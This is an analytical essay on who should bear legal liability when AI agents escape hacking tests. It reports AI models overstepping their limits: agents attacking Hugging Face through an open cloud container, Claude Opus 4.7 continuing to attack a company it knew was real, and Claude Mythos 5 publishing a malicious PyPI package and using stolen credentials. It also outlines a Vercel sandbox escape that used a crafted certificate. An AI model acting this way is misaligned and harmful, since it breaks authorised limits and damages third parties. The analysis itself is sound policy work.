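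In June, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used the same suit to ask for an order halting OpenAI's model development, Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The case is in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). A win on Florida's original claims would concern harm involving a chatbot that the public uses, and would leave open what a lab owes a stranger whose servers its agents attack. At least eight states, including Florida, have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, according to Boone, but their claims have little bearing on containment.

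*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), a 30 September article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports on a suit over attacks by OpenAI's agents. The date and subject match a case that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the day before in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and that this was also an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

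The computer crime law covers a person who "knowingly" gets into a system without permission or causes someone else to. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Knowledge is probably the hardest part of the case to prove. The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST has to persuade the court that the agents' knowledge counts as the company's, or that people at OpenAI knew enough about the earlier escapes and chose not to look further. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST claims that OpenAI did know its agents were out of control. A recent California law, AB 316, stops a defendant from arguing that its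 AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not prove what anyone at the company knew.

LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's staff say they diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public on the incident. This argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna.

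LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, wants a court order forbidding the company from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either itself or through its agents. The law already forbids such access, but a company that violates a court order can also be held in contempt. Because the proposed wording covers only knowing access, it might not apply to an escape that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, which could cover how OpenAI runs its tests. It seeks no money beyond legal fees. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

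LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not acted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. LASST's suit and Florida's request appear to have produced no ruling by early December. Neither they nor California's suit asks a court to decide who should pay for Hugging Face's losses.

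### Liability without carelessness

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, even a careful defendant has to pay for the harm. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, so someone mauled by an escaped tiger does not have to prove that the cage was badly built.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued for extending the rule to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous activity". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, defines this as an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone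 involved takes reasonable care.

Weil's main objection to negligence liability is that the victim has to identify a precaution the lab should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably safe, so a lab could follow every accepted practice and still cause serious harm, and the victim would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the lab pays whether or not it followed accepted practice, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no judge or expert witness has thought of.

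Strict liability also affects how much testing a lab does. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that courts applying negligence law mostly consider how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they did too much of it. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorized access to real systems. The risk in any single run was small, and a court might well find that each run was reasonable. Under strict liability, the lab would have to consider the total expected damage when choosing how many runs to do.

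Strict liability would also spare victims most of the fight over evidence of carelessness. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, noted that in both, the party that caused the harm held the main record of what had happened. An outside victim would need those records to prove carelessness, and even a state with subpoena power can find them hard to get. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported Bonta's accusation that OpenAI had stonewalled the state's investigation, though OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Under strict liability, the victim would still have to show whose agent did the damage, which Hugging Face could not do on its own for more than a week.

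The rule would also prevent the lab from avoiding liability by arguing that the flaw in Artifactory was unknown. Much of the doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner had a reservoir built above disused mine shafts that he did not know about. The water burst through them and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself.

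OpenAI's reply to California may help Weil's case. If every major lab has trouble controlling its agents, and the labs are taking reasonable care, then reasonable care does not remove the risk. That is close to the Restatement's first condition. The second is easier to meet if a court defines the activity narrowly, because millions of people use AI but very few companies run thousands of agents on hacking tasks with the filters off.

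The biggest obstacle in the July case is that the Restatement's rule covers only physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to land or tangible property. Hugging Face lost time, money and the secrecy of its credentials and code, and a court could easily hold that none of these counts as physical harm. The rule would fit much better if the agents had disabled hospital equipment. Unless courts or legislators extend it to purely digital losses, this kind of strict liability would probably not compensate Hugging Face.

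Weil's larger concern is a disaster so big that no company could pay for it. He proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the lab's conduct also risked such a disaster, even without malice or recklessness, and requiring labs to carry liability insurance. The July incident would be an obvious candidate for punitive damages, because the damage was modest and the same agents could have attacked something more important. But a court would have to put a price on a catastrophe that did not happen, and reasonable experts could disagree about its probability by a factor of a thousand.

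Other scholars would keep negligence as the main basis for liability. Bryan Choi argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that it focuses courts on the people who build and manage AI systems and on what they did. This argument has some merit. A negligence trial over the July breach would examine why OpenAI resumed its tests and who approved the network design, and other labs could learn from the answers. A strict liability trial could end without anyone having to explain those decisions. But Weil's rule is better for compensating victims, provided that it covers the kind of loss they suffered.

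### Would liability discourage safety tests?

Hacking tests partly serve the public because they can show how dangerous a model is before the public can use it, and the lab needs that knowledge to choose suitable safeguards. If a lab had to pay for every accident during a test, it might run fewer or easier tests and then release a model it understood less well.

How much liability discourages testing depends on how far it extends. A rule that covered only tests would be perverse, because a lab could escape it by skipping them. Weil's proposal also covers deployment, so a lab that released a poorly tested model would be liable for the damage it did later, and testing would usually be cheaper. Liability also adds little to the cost of a test that stays contained. It mainly penalises poorly contained tests, which the public has most reason to discourage.

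Liability may discourage disclosure. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It informed its contractor and tried to contact the three affected organizations four days later. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. One of the three incidents involved a database with several hundred rows of real data, and its owner might never have learned of the break-in if Anthropic had not looked. Under strict liability, a lab that searches its old transcripts could find evidence against itself, so some labs would be tempted not to search.

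A legal duty to keep records and report incidents would reduce that temptation, and lower damages for labs that come forward promptly might too, though neither would remove it completely. This seems to justify pairing liability with reporting rules, but not leaving victims to pay for the damage. If the public wants more safety testing than labs will pay for, a government can subsidise it directly, instead of making the companies that agents happen to attack subsidise it through their losses.

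### Handing the job to a contractor

Labs often hire specialist firms to build tests and help run them. All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of these firms. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's instructions said everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection.

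In one exercise, Irregular gave a fictional target the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so in four runs it attacked the real company and took credentials. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

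Irregular was part of the cause, but Anthropic chose to run the models without their usual safeguards and wrote instructions that set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic also acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Checking every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

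The models' behaviour was Anthropic's responsibility too. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but dismissed the idea, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Irregular could have closed the connection, but only Anthropic could train its models to stop. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, which seems fair for the research model but generous for Opus 4.7.

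Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The company tied this to a "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice of looking for causes without assigning fault, so the statement is best read as a promise about repairs and does not commit Anthropic to paying anybody. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, and attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Even if Meta is right about the cause, the hacked company would still want to know whom to hold responsible, and it presumably had no contract with Irregular.

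Meta's argument has some legal support. American courts generally do not hold a company liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but they make exceptions for especially dangerous work. A victim would argue that hacking tests without safeguards qualify. *Rylands* also supports the victim, because the mill owner had to pay even though the engineers and contractors he hired to build his reservoir were the ones who found the old shafts and failed to deal with them.

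There are good reasons to keep the lab liable to outsiders. If hiring a contractor transferred the whole duty, a lab could reduce its liability by choosing a small firm that couldn't afford to compensate victims. The lab also selects the contractor and can set the terms. It can require proof that the network is closed before it supplies a model, as well as an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the lab's losses if the contractor makes a mistake. The indemnity would still give the contractor a financial reason to be careful, and victims could sue the lab without having to work out which of the two had misunderstood the other.

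A lab that must answer for everything an outside evaluator does will want more control over how the evaluator works, and some of that control could affect the results. This is a drawback of the rule, because Anthropic values outside evaluators partly for their independence. The lab can probably limit the problem by inspecting the network and leaving the choice of tasks to the evaluator, though the tasks can be dangerous too, as the fictional company's name in the first incident shows.

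Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with labs, evaluators and sandbox platforms require notice of an incident that starts in someone else's environment and reaches their own. This advice is useful for companies that have such agreements, but the company whose name Irregular accidentally used may have had none.

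## The case for holding the tenant responsible

Modal's tenant may have owed Hugging Face a duty of its own, even though OpenAI had a duty to contain its agents. The tenant had no part in the escape, but it had put a machine on the internet that would run code for anyone, and the agents used that machine against someone else. The case for holding the tenant responsible is that only the tenant knew who the application was for, and it could easily have kept everyone else out.

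### The tenant's choice

Only the tenant could say whether its application was meant for the public. It was probably more like a team's internal tool than a public website. CyberGym scores an agent by running the attack it submits, so whoever set up the application may only have needed it to accept submissions from their own tests. They could have required a password and given it to those tests. Modal also recommends that customers accept traffic only from known addresses, which would suit an application with few users.

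Claims Journal reported that Jingxuan He, the CyberGym researcher, also faulted whoever set up this copy for leaving it open. He and Modal both have reasons to blame the tenant, since he helped write the benchmark and Modal ran the platform. But Hugging Face, which did neither, also described the sandbox as "public", according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*, and the case depends mostly on the sandbox having been public.

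The contract offers limited support for holding the tenant responsible. Modal may have written its clearest statement of the customer's duties after the breach, and the tenant made any promises to Modal alone.

More importantly, leaving out the login saved the tenant a few minutes at most, while the damage from an attack launched through the container fell mainly on Hugging Face, which had no way of knowing that the container existed. People who save effort by putting strangers at risk have little reason to change unless they have to pay for some of the harm.

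### How many services are open

Many people mistakenly leave AI model services open to anyone on the internet. The best long-run data concern Ollama, a free program with no built-in login that runs language models on the user's own machine. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans, over a year, of every address in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system. The scans found 10,473 open Ollama services on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they found open services at 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on a single day and about a tenth on 90 days or more. The five networks with the most open services all belonged to cloud or hosting companies.

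The scans could count open services but not closed ones, so they don't show what share of cloud customers leave a service open. The yearly total is less reliable than the daily figures because a server that restarts may come back at a new address and be counted twice.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,233 of 7,973 live MCP servers (about 41%) let anyone use their tools. The researchers found candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then contacted each one to check that it was an MCP server.

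Other studies found lower rates. *Exposed by Design* (2026) drew on eleven sources, including code repositories and public records of web certificates. In one run in July 2026, it found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census that corrected for false alarms in automated scanning, put the figure at 6.8%. The studies looked for servers in different places and counted exposure differently, so the range from 7% to 41% is no basis for estimating how many cloud customers in general leave systems open, but it does suggest that the tenant's mistake was ordinary.

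Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. (One was an internal customer database that gave out more than 5,000 records.) The tenant's application was also a testing tool, and its owner may have thought it contained nothing worth stealing. But the agents mostly needed a machine to run their programs and relay their traffic, which even an empty container can do.

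### How quickly strangers find them

Researchers measure how quickly intruders arrive by setting up honeypots, decoys that look like real systems. One at the University of Dhaka drew its first attack in less than an hour and 63,247 attacks in 12 days, according to *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Older studies by security companies found even shorter times. In a 2023 study by Orca, described by TechTarget, somebody found the decoy web servers within three minutes. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, ran 320 honeypots in 2021 and reported that attackers needed only a few minutes. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but the university also found that attacks begin quickly.

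Honeypots were also running during the July attack. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports on four fake Ollama servers, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, that ran from 29 June to 20 September. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked for information, such as which models the server had. A few visitors tried to read files containing credentials or to install cryptocurrency miners.

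Cloud addresses may attract more scanning than others. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) counted about 55 scanners per address on its cloud sensors, against 2.4 and 0.07 on two other networks. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a scanner that sweeps a whole network counts only once however many addresses it tries, which lowers the per-address figure for large networks.

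An owner who leaves a service open should therefore expect uninvited visitors, probably soon. The tenant's case differs slightly from that of the honeypots, which usually sit at IP addresses that a scanner can try one after another. A visitor to a Modal application has to learn or guess its domain name. That may have kept the tenant's application hidden for a while, but it gives much weaker protection than a password.

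### What regulators expect of a careless owner

US regulators already treat some carelessness of this kind as unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair business practices, meaning those that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2012 the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham after intruders broke into its network three times and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The agency alleged that Wyndham had used easily guessed passwords and failed to install firewalls where needed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the ban could cover such failures, and Wyndham settled that December.

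Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, is a closer comparison because it was a cloud customer. In 2018 an employee posted the login details for its AWS account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and intruders used Drizly's servers to mine cryptocurrency. Two years later another intruder took data on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC treated the first episode as a warning the company should have heeded. Its final order, issued in January 2023, requires Drizly to run a security programme and binds its chief executive personally.

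The FTC's cases against Wyndham and Drizly protected people who had given those companies their data. Hugging Face had given the tenant no data, and the FTC was not enforcing a duty to strangers who might be attacked from the companies' machines.

The law may reach a little further than those two cases. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the company behind Qchex, a website that let users create cheques without properly verifying that they owned the bank account. Many of the victims had never used the site. The FTC could try a similar argument against a business whose open servers helped to harm consumers who weren't its customers. But the FTC has little power over most nonprofits, so it probably couldn't act against a tenant that is a university research group.

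### Keys in the car

Courts have more experience with a similar problem involving cars. An owner leaves the keys in a parked car, and a thief drives off and hits somebody. The thief usually can't pay, so the injured person sues the owner. Many American courts reject these claims. Some find that the owner has no duty to protect other road users from a thief, and others find that the thief's driving caused the injury rather than the owner's carelessness.

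Other courts let a jury decide. In *Ney v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1954), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a claim against a taxi company whose driver had left the key in an unattended cab. The court relied partly on a state law that required drivers to remove the key. Tennessee's highest court also left the question to a jury in *McClenahan v. Cooley* (1991), after a thief fleeing the police had killed another driver.

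California has decisions on both sides. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), its Supreme Court refused to hold a car owner liable for harm a thief caused with her car. The court reasoned that even if she should have foreseen the theft, she had no reason to think the thief would drive badly. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court ruled that the owners of an unlocked bulldozer could be liable after some men who had been drinking started it and could not stop it. People are tempted to try a bulldozer, few of them can control it, and it can do enormous damage.

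The reasoning in *Richards* would help the tenant less than it helped the car owner. Most car thieves want the car, and many never hit anyone. But a stranger who routes traffic through a tenant's container is quite likely to be hiding an attack, so a tenant who should foresee the intrusion should usually foresee the harm too.

The comparison is inexact in other ways, some of which favour the tenant. The application's purpose was to run code that other people sent, which is more like lending a car to anyone who asks than leaving the keys in it. Courts generally hold a lender liable only if the lender knew, or should have known, that the borrower was dangerous. A thief also needs the car to cause the crash, whereas the agents could already reach the internet through Artifactory, so Hugging Face would have to show that the container made enough of a difference. And the tenant broke no equivalent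 of the Illinois law on keys, because no general American law requires web applications to have a login.

Unlike cloud customers, car owners usually have to carry liability insurance, so a victim who wins a ruling against one is likely to get some money.

The case against the tenant is stronger in one way than the case against the owner of a stolen car, who can do little until the police find it. The tenant still had its container and could have switched it off.

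### A victim, and perhaps a student

The agents wronged the tenant too, which is a good reason for the tenant to have its own claim against OpenAI. But this does not show that the tenant took enough care to protect other people. The owner of a stolen car is also a victim, and some courts hold the owner liable anyway.

Negligence law will make little allowance for inexperience if the tenant is a student or a small research group. American courts generally expect a learner driver to drive as carefully as anyone else. The tenant's size matters more to whether liability would do any good. A large award could ruin a student and still leave most of Hugging Face's loss unpaid, and other researchers might respond by keeping useful benchmarks offline. These are stronger reasons to limit what a small tenant pays than to excuse it from adding a login, which a student can do as easily as a large company.

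The tenant almost certainly did not expect an escaped frontier model. Even the people who wrote the tests had not seen anything like it. In a Bloomberg News interview, republished by The Star as *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), Jingxuan He said that models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but had stayed inside the sandbox and the code repositories that the testers provided. His team had built a mechanism to detect cheating, but he was surprised that the models went into another company's infrastructure.

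However, courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, and seldom require it to have foreseen the exact attacker. Human intruders have relayed attacks through other people's machines for decades. The tenant was also testing how well AI models can hack, so it had more reason than most cloud customers to take that risk seriously. The novelty of the attackers may still justify assigning the tenant a smaller share of the loss, since about 700 agents working together could do more damage than the ordinary intruder a login would mainly have been meant to stop.

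### An open setting and a flaw in the code

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, described an endpoint without a login and, according to Nolan, also said the customer's code contained a security gap. That gap could have been the missing login or a separate flaw in the program. The law should probably be stricter about a missing login, because a tenant can check for it by visiting the address without a password. Flaws in code are much harder to find, and careful programmers miss some, so a court would have to decide how much testing a reasonable tenant would do.

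Someone other than the tenant may have introduced any flaw in the program. If it was in the published version of CyberGym, everyone who ran that version had the same flaw, and the tenant's mistake was to run it where strangers could reach it. Jingxuan He has since said that evaluation software must become more secure, and that developers should have to give "formal guarantees" that an AI cannot exploit their code. Such guarantees require mathematical proofs about the code, which hardly any small research group could have supplied in July 2026.

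The missing login would matter even if there was a flaw. With a login in place, the agents would have had to steal a password or get around the check before they could use the flaw.

How much the tenant is to blame for the setting itself depends on how the application came to be open. *Same Name, Different Server* attributes much of the exposure among MCP servers to templates and frameworks in which the easiest way to start a server also leaves it open. If the tenant used one of the Web Functions that Modal makes public by default, it may never have decided to admit the public. A tenant that turned off a protection would be harder to defend.

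### Watching how the application is used

A duty to secure an application could also include a duty to notice when somebody misuses it. The agents had control of the container by Thursday 9 July and were still using it on Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out of its own systems. Someone who checked the container's connections, which included one to Hugging Face's private network, would probably have seen that something was wrong.

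The customer would have had some difficulty checking for an intruder. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on a Saturday, when a small team might not have been at work. Modal currently keeps a customer's logs for one day on its Starter plan and 30 days on its Team plan, so a Starter customer who checked on Monday would have lost Thursday's logs. The logs mainly record what a program prints, so they might not show an intruder's connections. In its table of duties, Modal tells customers to "monitor your applications and design for failover", but this could refer to outages as easily as to attacks.

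A tenant's monitoring duties should depend on whom it lets in. A team that requires a login knows who its users are and needs to check only for unusual activity among them. A tenant that chooses to run code for anyone on the internet creates a larger risk, so it is reasonable to expect it to set an alert for unexpected use and respond quickly when somebody reports an attack. Few research groups have the staff for round-the-clock monitoring, whereas Modal says it already monitors its platform continuously.

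## The case for holding the compute provider responsible

Modal chose the default settings for every customer's application, while its tenant was responsible for just one application. A compute provider also carries all of its customers' traffic and can usually switch off a customer's program in minutes. People who would hold the provider responsible argue that one company can therefore prevent or end a problem that thousands of tenants would otherwise have to handle separately. The provider can also spread the cost of a safeguard, or of a victim's claim, across its customers' bills, which matters if the tenant is a student who can't pay.

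### Defaults, traffic and the off switch

An article in Dark Reading, a security news site, notes that cloud customers often don't know who should adjust the default settings, and that new customers don't always know which ones to change. If each side expects the other to act, the provider's defaults stay in place. Customers of the bank Capital One made a related argument against Amazon after a breach in 2019.

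The provider can also see more traffic than any tenant can. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already meter the data entering and leaving their machines, sometimes to bill for it. A tenant can watch only its own programs, but a provider could notice the same intruder in several customers' containers. It is less clear how much Modal could see in July.

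Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", and providers commonly do it. Shutting down one particular AI model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it. That limit would hardly have mattered in July, because the agents' models ran at OpenAI and only their commands and traffic passed through Modal. Closing the tenant's container was enough to stop the agents from using it, and only Modal or the tenant could close it.

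### "Shared fate" and "secure by design"

Google has accepted part of this argument. Google Cloud says that the shared-responsibility model does too little to make customers more secure, because most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, every service has its own settings, and the services keep changing. It also says that when something goes wrong, it is often unclear which side should do what.

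Under "shared fate", Google supplies blueprints, which are ready-made configurations with its security recommendations already switched on, so customers don't have to work out every setting alone. Google also offers tools that look for threats and risky settings, and it has arranged cyber insurance with Munich Re and Allianz. Customers can share data about their security with the insurers to get a quote, so a well-protected customer will presumably pay less.

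Despite the name, Google does not promise to share a customer's losses. The customer buys the insurance, and the insurer pays. Google also says that customers always remain responsible for their access policies, so a missing login would still be the customer's mistake. The programme is for Google's customers, and a victim like Hugging Face may not be one.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes a broader version of the argument. It launched its "secure by design" programme in April 2023 to move security work from the users of technology to its makers. ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge* quotes the agency's statement that the burden falls "disproportionately on the shoulders of consumers and small organizations".

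Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals, which include reducing the use of default passwords and reducing whole classes of vulnerability. According to the pledge, most of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit belong to classes that manufacturers can often prevent at scale. An address that somebody forgot to protect is a mistake in the settings, not a flaw in the code, but the same reasoning applies because thousands of customers can make the same mistake and the provider can make it less likely for all of them at once.

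The pledge began with 68 companies and had 367 by 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. Because signing is voluntary, the pledge is some evidence of what the industry thinks it can achieve, but victims cannot enforce it.

### Amazon's storage buckets

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a clear example of a provider taking over a task from its customers. Customers of its storage service, S3, keep files in "buckets". New buckets have always been private, but some customers accidentally made theirs public. In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that stops a customer from making a bucket public. It was on by default for buckets created on AWS's website, but customers who created buckets with code had to turn it on.

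In April 2023 AWS began blocking public access by default on every new bucket. The change took a little over three weeks to reach all regions, according to AWS (2023). A customer who tries to open a new bucket now gets an error message and has to delete the block first, which requires a separate permission. In *Heads-Up*, the blog post explaining the change, AWS said that most applications do not need public buckets. Customers still decide which buckets to open, but AWS has taken responsibility for catching the ones they open by accident.

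AWS said in its *Advanced Notice* (2022) that the change would not affect existing buckets, presumably because closing them would have broken websites that relied on them. Buckets that customers had already exposed therefore stayed exposed. AWS also took more than four years to make an optional protection the default for every new bucket.

In July 2026 Modal was partway through a similar change. Its new Servers and Endpoints required a token by default, but its older Web Functions did not. If the tenant used a Web Function, a critic can say that Modal had already recognised the safer default but had not extended it to the product that needed it. Modal could answer that the new products were two weeks old and that a sudden change to Web Functions would have broken its customers' applications. If the tenant used a Server and switched the protection off, this complaint against Modal mostly fails.

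### Who could prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers often answer such questions by looking for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to take the precaution, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and prevention.

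Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 10,000 tenants, each with an application at a web address. Of these tenants, 8,000 want their application private and 2,000 want it public. A tenant's time costs $100 an hour, and each application that is open by mistake causes an average of $1,000 of harm a year.

Suppose every tenant spends half an hour a year checking its own address, and 2% of the private applications (160) are still open. Now suppose instead that the provider spends $150,000 a year requiring a login across the whole platform. The 2,000 tenants with public applications each spend 15 minutes switching the requirement off, and 20 of the other tenants switch it off by mistake.

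| Yearly cost (invented) | Each tenant checks | Platform requires a login |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's work | $0 | $150,000 |
| Tenants' time | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm from applications open by mistake | $160,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $660,000 | $220,000 |

The platform-wide login costs a third as much, mainly because 8,000 tenants no longer have to do anything. But the answer depends on several of the assumptions:

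- **The number of tenants.** The provider's $150,000 is a fixed cost. With 1,000 tenants in the same proportions, the tenants' own checks would cost $66,000 in total and the login requirement $157,000. The two are equal at about 2,500 tenants.
- **The work of switching it off.** If this cost each public tenant more than $245, or about two and a half hours, the tenants' own checks would be cheaper. That could easily happen with existing applications, since a shop whose website suddenly asks visitors for a password may lose more than $245 in an afternoon. AWS avoided the problem by changing only new buckets.
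- **The time a check takes.** Opening an address without a password takes a minute or two. If tenants needed no longer than that, and still caught as many mistakes, their checks would be slightly cheaper than the login requirement. Half an hour is more realistic for a tenant that has to find all its addresses and learn what the settings do.
- **How tenants respond.** If more than 460 private applications ended up open under the login requirement, it would lose its advantage. That is almost three times as many as when the tenants do their own checks.

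The answer also depends on whether one considers a single accident or all of them. In July the tenant could have added a login by changing one setting, which is far less work than building any safeguard for Modal's whole platform. A court that looked only at that application might therefore hold the tenant responsible, while a regulator setting a rule for every application would have good reason to hold the provider responsible. Both comparisons leave out OpenAI, and a login on Modal would have closed only one of the agents' routes.

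### A flaw in the platform itself

Modal and OpenAI both say Modal's isolation held. If so, the tenant could have closed the opening without Modal's help, and the complaint against Modal is about its defaults, monitoring and response. A provider's position is much weaker when its own sandbox fails, because a tenant usually can't detect the flaw and can't repair it.

In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running untrusted code. Tenants can give the sandbox an allowlist of the only outside servers it may contact. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how AIR got around the allowlist. The researchers crafted a digital certificate, a file that computers normally use to prove their identity, and sent it from the sandbox to an approved server. The certificate caused that server to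 send a request, which could carry secrets, to another server that the researchers controlled. The sandbox's filter did not block this because the sandbox itself had contacted only an approved address.

AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but could not rule it out. The flaw had apparently existed for a long time. AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, told Smalley that Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

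The flaw harms the more careful tenants. Vercel gives sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default, so only tenants that set up an allowlist were relying on the filter, which didn't fully work. If an agent escaped by this route, it would make little sense to blame the tenant. Vercel offered the filter as a protection and can warn its customers about the gap while it looks for a repair, though it could argue that the weakness lies partly in how other companies' servers handle certificates.

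For two weeks from 18 August, Vercel (2026) offered outside researchers up to $1 million in total for escaping its sandbox, including up to $50,000 for a flaw that exposed another tenant's data. AIR published its finding about six weeks after the contest closed. A provider that tests its product this hard might well defeat a negligence claim, and the victim would then recover damages only under strict liability.

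Vercel's default of unrestricted internet access is easier to defend than a default without a login. Most programs have to download software packages before they can run, so a sandbox that blocked all outbound traffic would fail at once for many customers. As a compromise, Vercel suggests that customers download what they need, close the connection and only then start the untrusted program. A provider could make that sequence the default for customers who say they are running AI agents.

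### Identification, reporting and shutdown

Proposals to give compute providers duties over AI are older than the July breach, and most address a different danger. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government make providers verify who their biggest AI customers are, much as banks have to verify theirs. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

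Heim and colleagues expanded this into four roles for a provider. It would secure the models on its machines, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify that customers are doing what they claim, and cut off those who break the rules. Regulators would use the provider as an intermediary, as they use airlines to check passengers' identities. These roles remain a proposal.

Their scheme covers only customers with enough computing power to build or run the most advanced models. One threshold they discuss, from a US executive order, is a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. Modal's tenant would have been far below that threshold. The scheme would mainly have applied to whoever supplied OpenAI's machines. Heim and colleagues would not let a lab avoid it by running its own data centre.

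They also suggest that future thresholds could reflect how much access a model has to the outside world and how far it can act without direct supervision. Such thresholds would fit the July agents better than one based on a count of operations.

The US government proposed a narrower rule in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The government could order providers to restrict or close the accounts of foreign attackers. A provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

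The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the rule's identity checks costly and burdensome, and asked the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 executive order behind them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised going ahead with only the identity checks for the time being, because the government had not yet worked out which AI models were dangerous enough to report.

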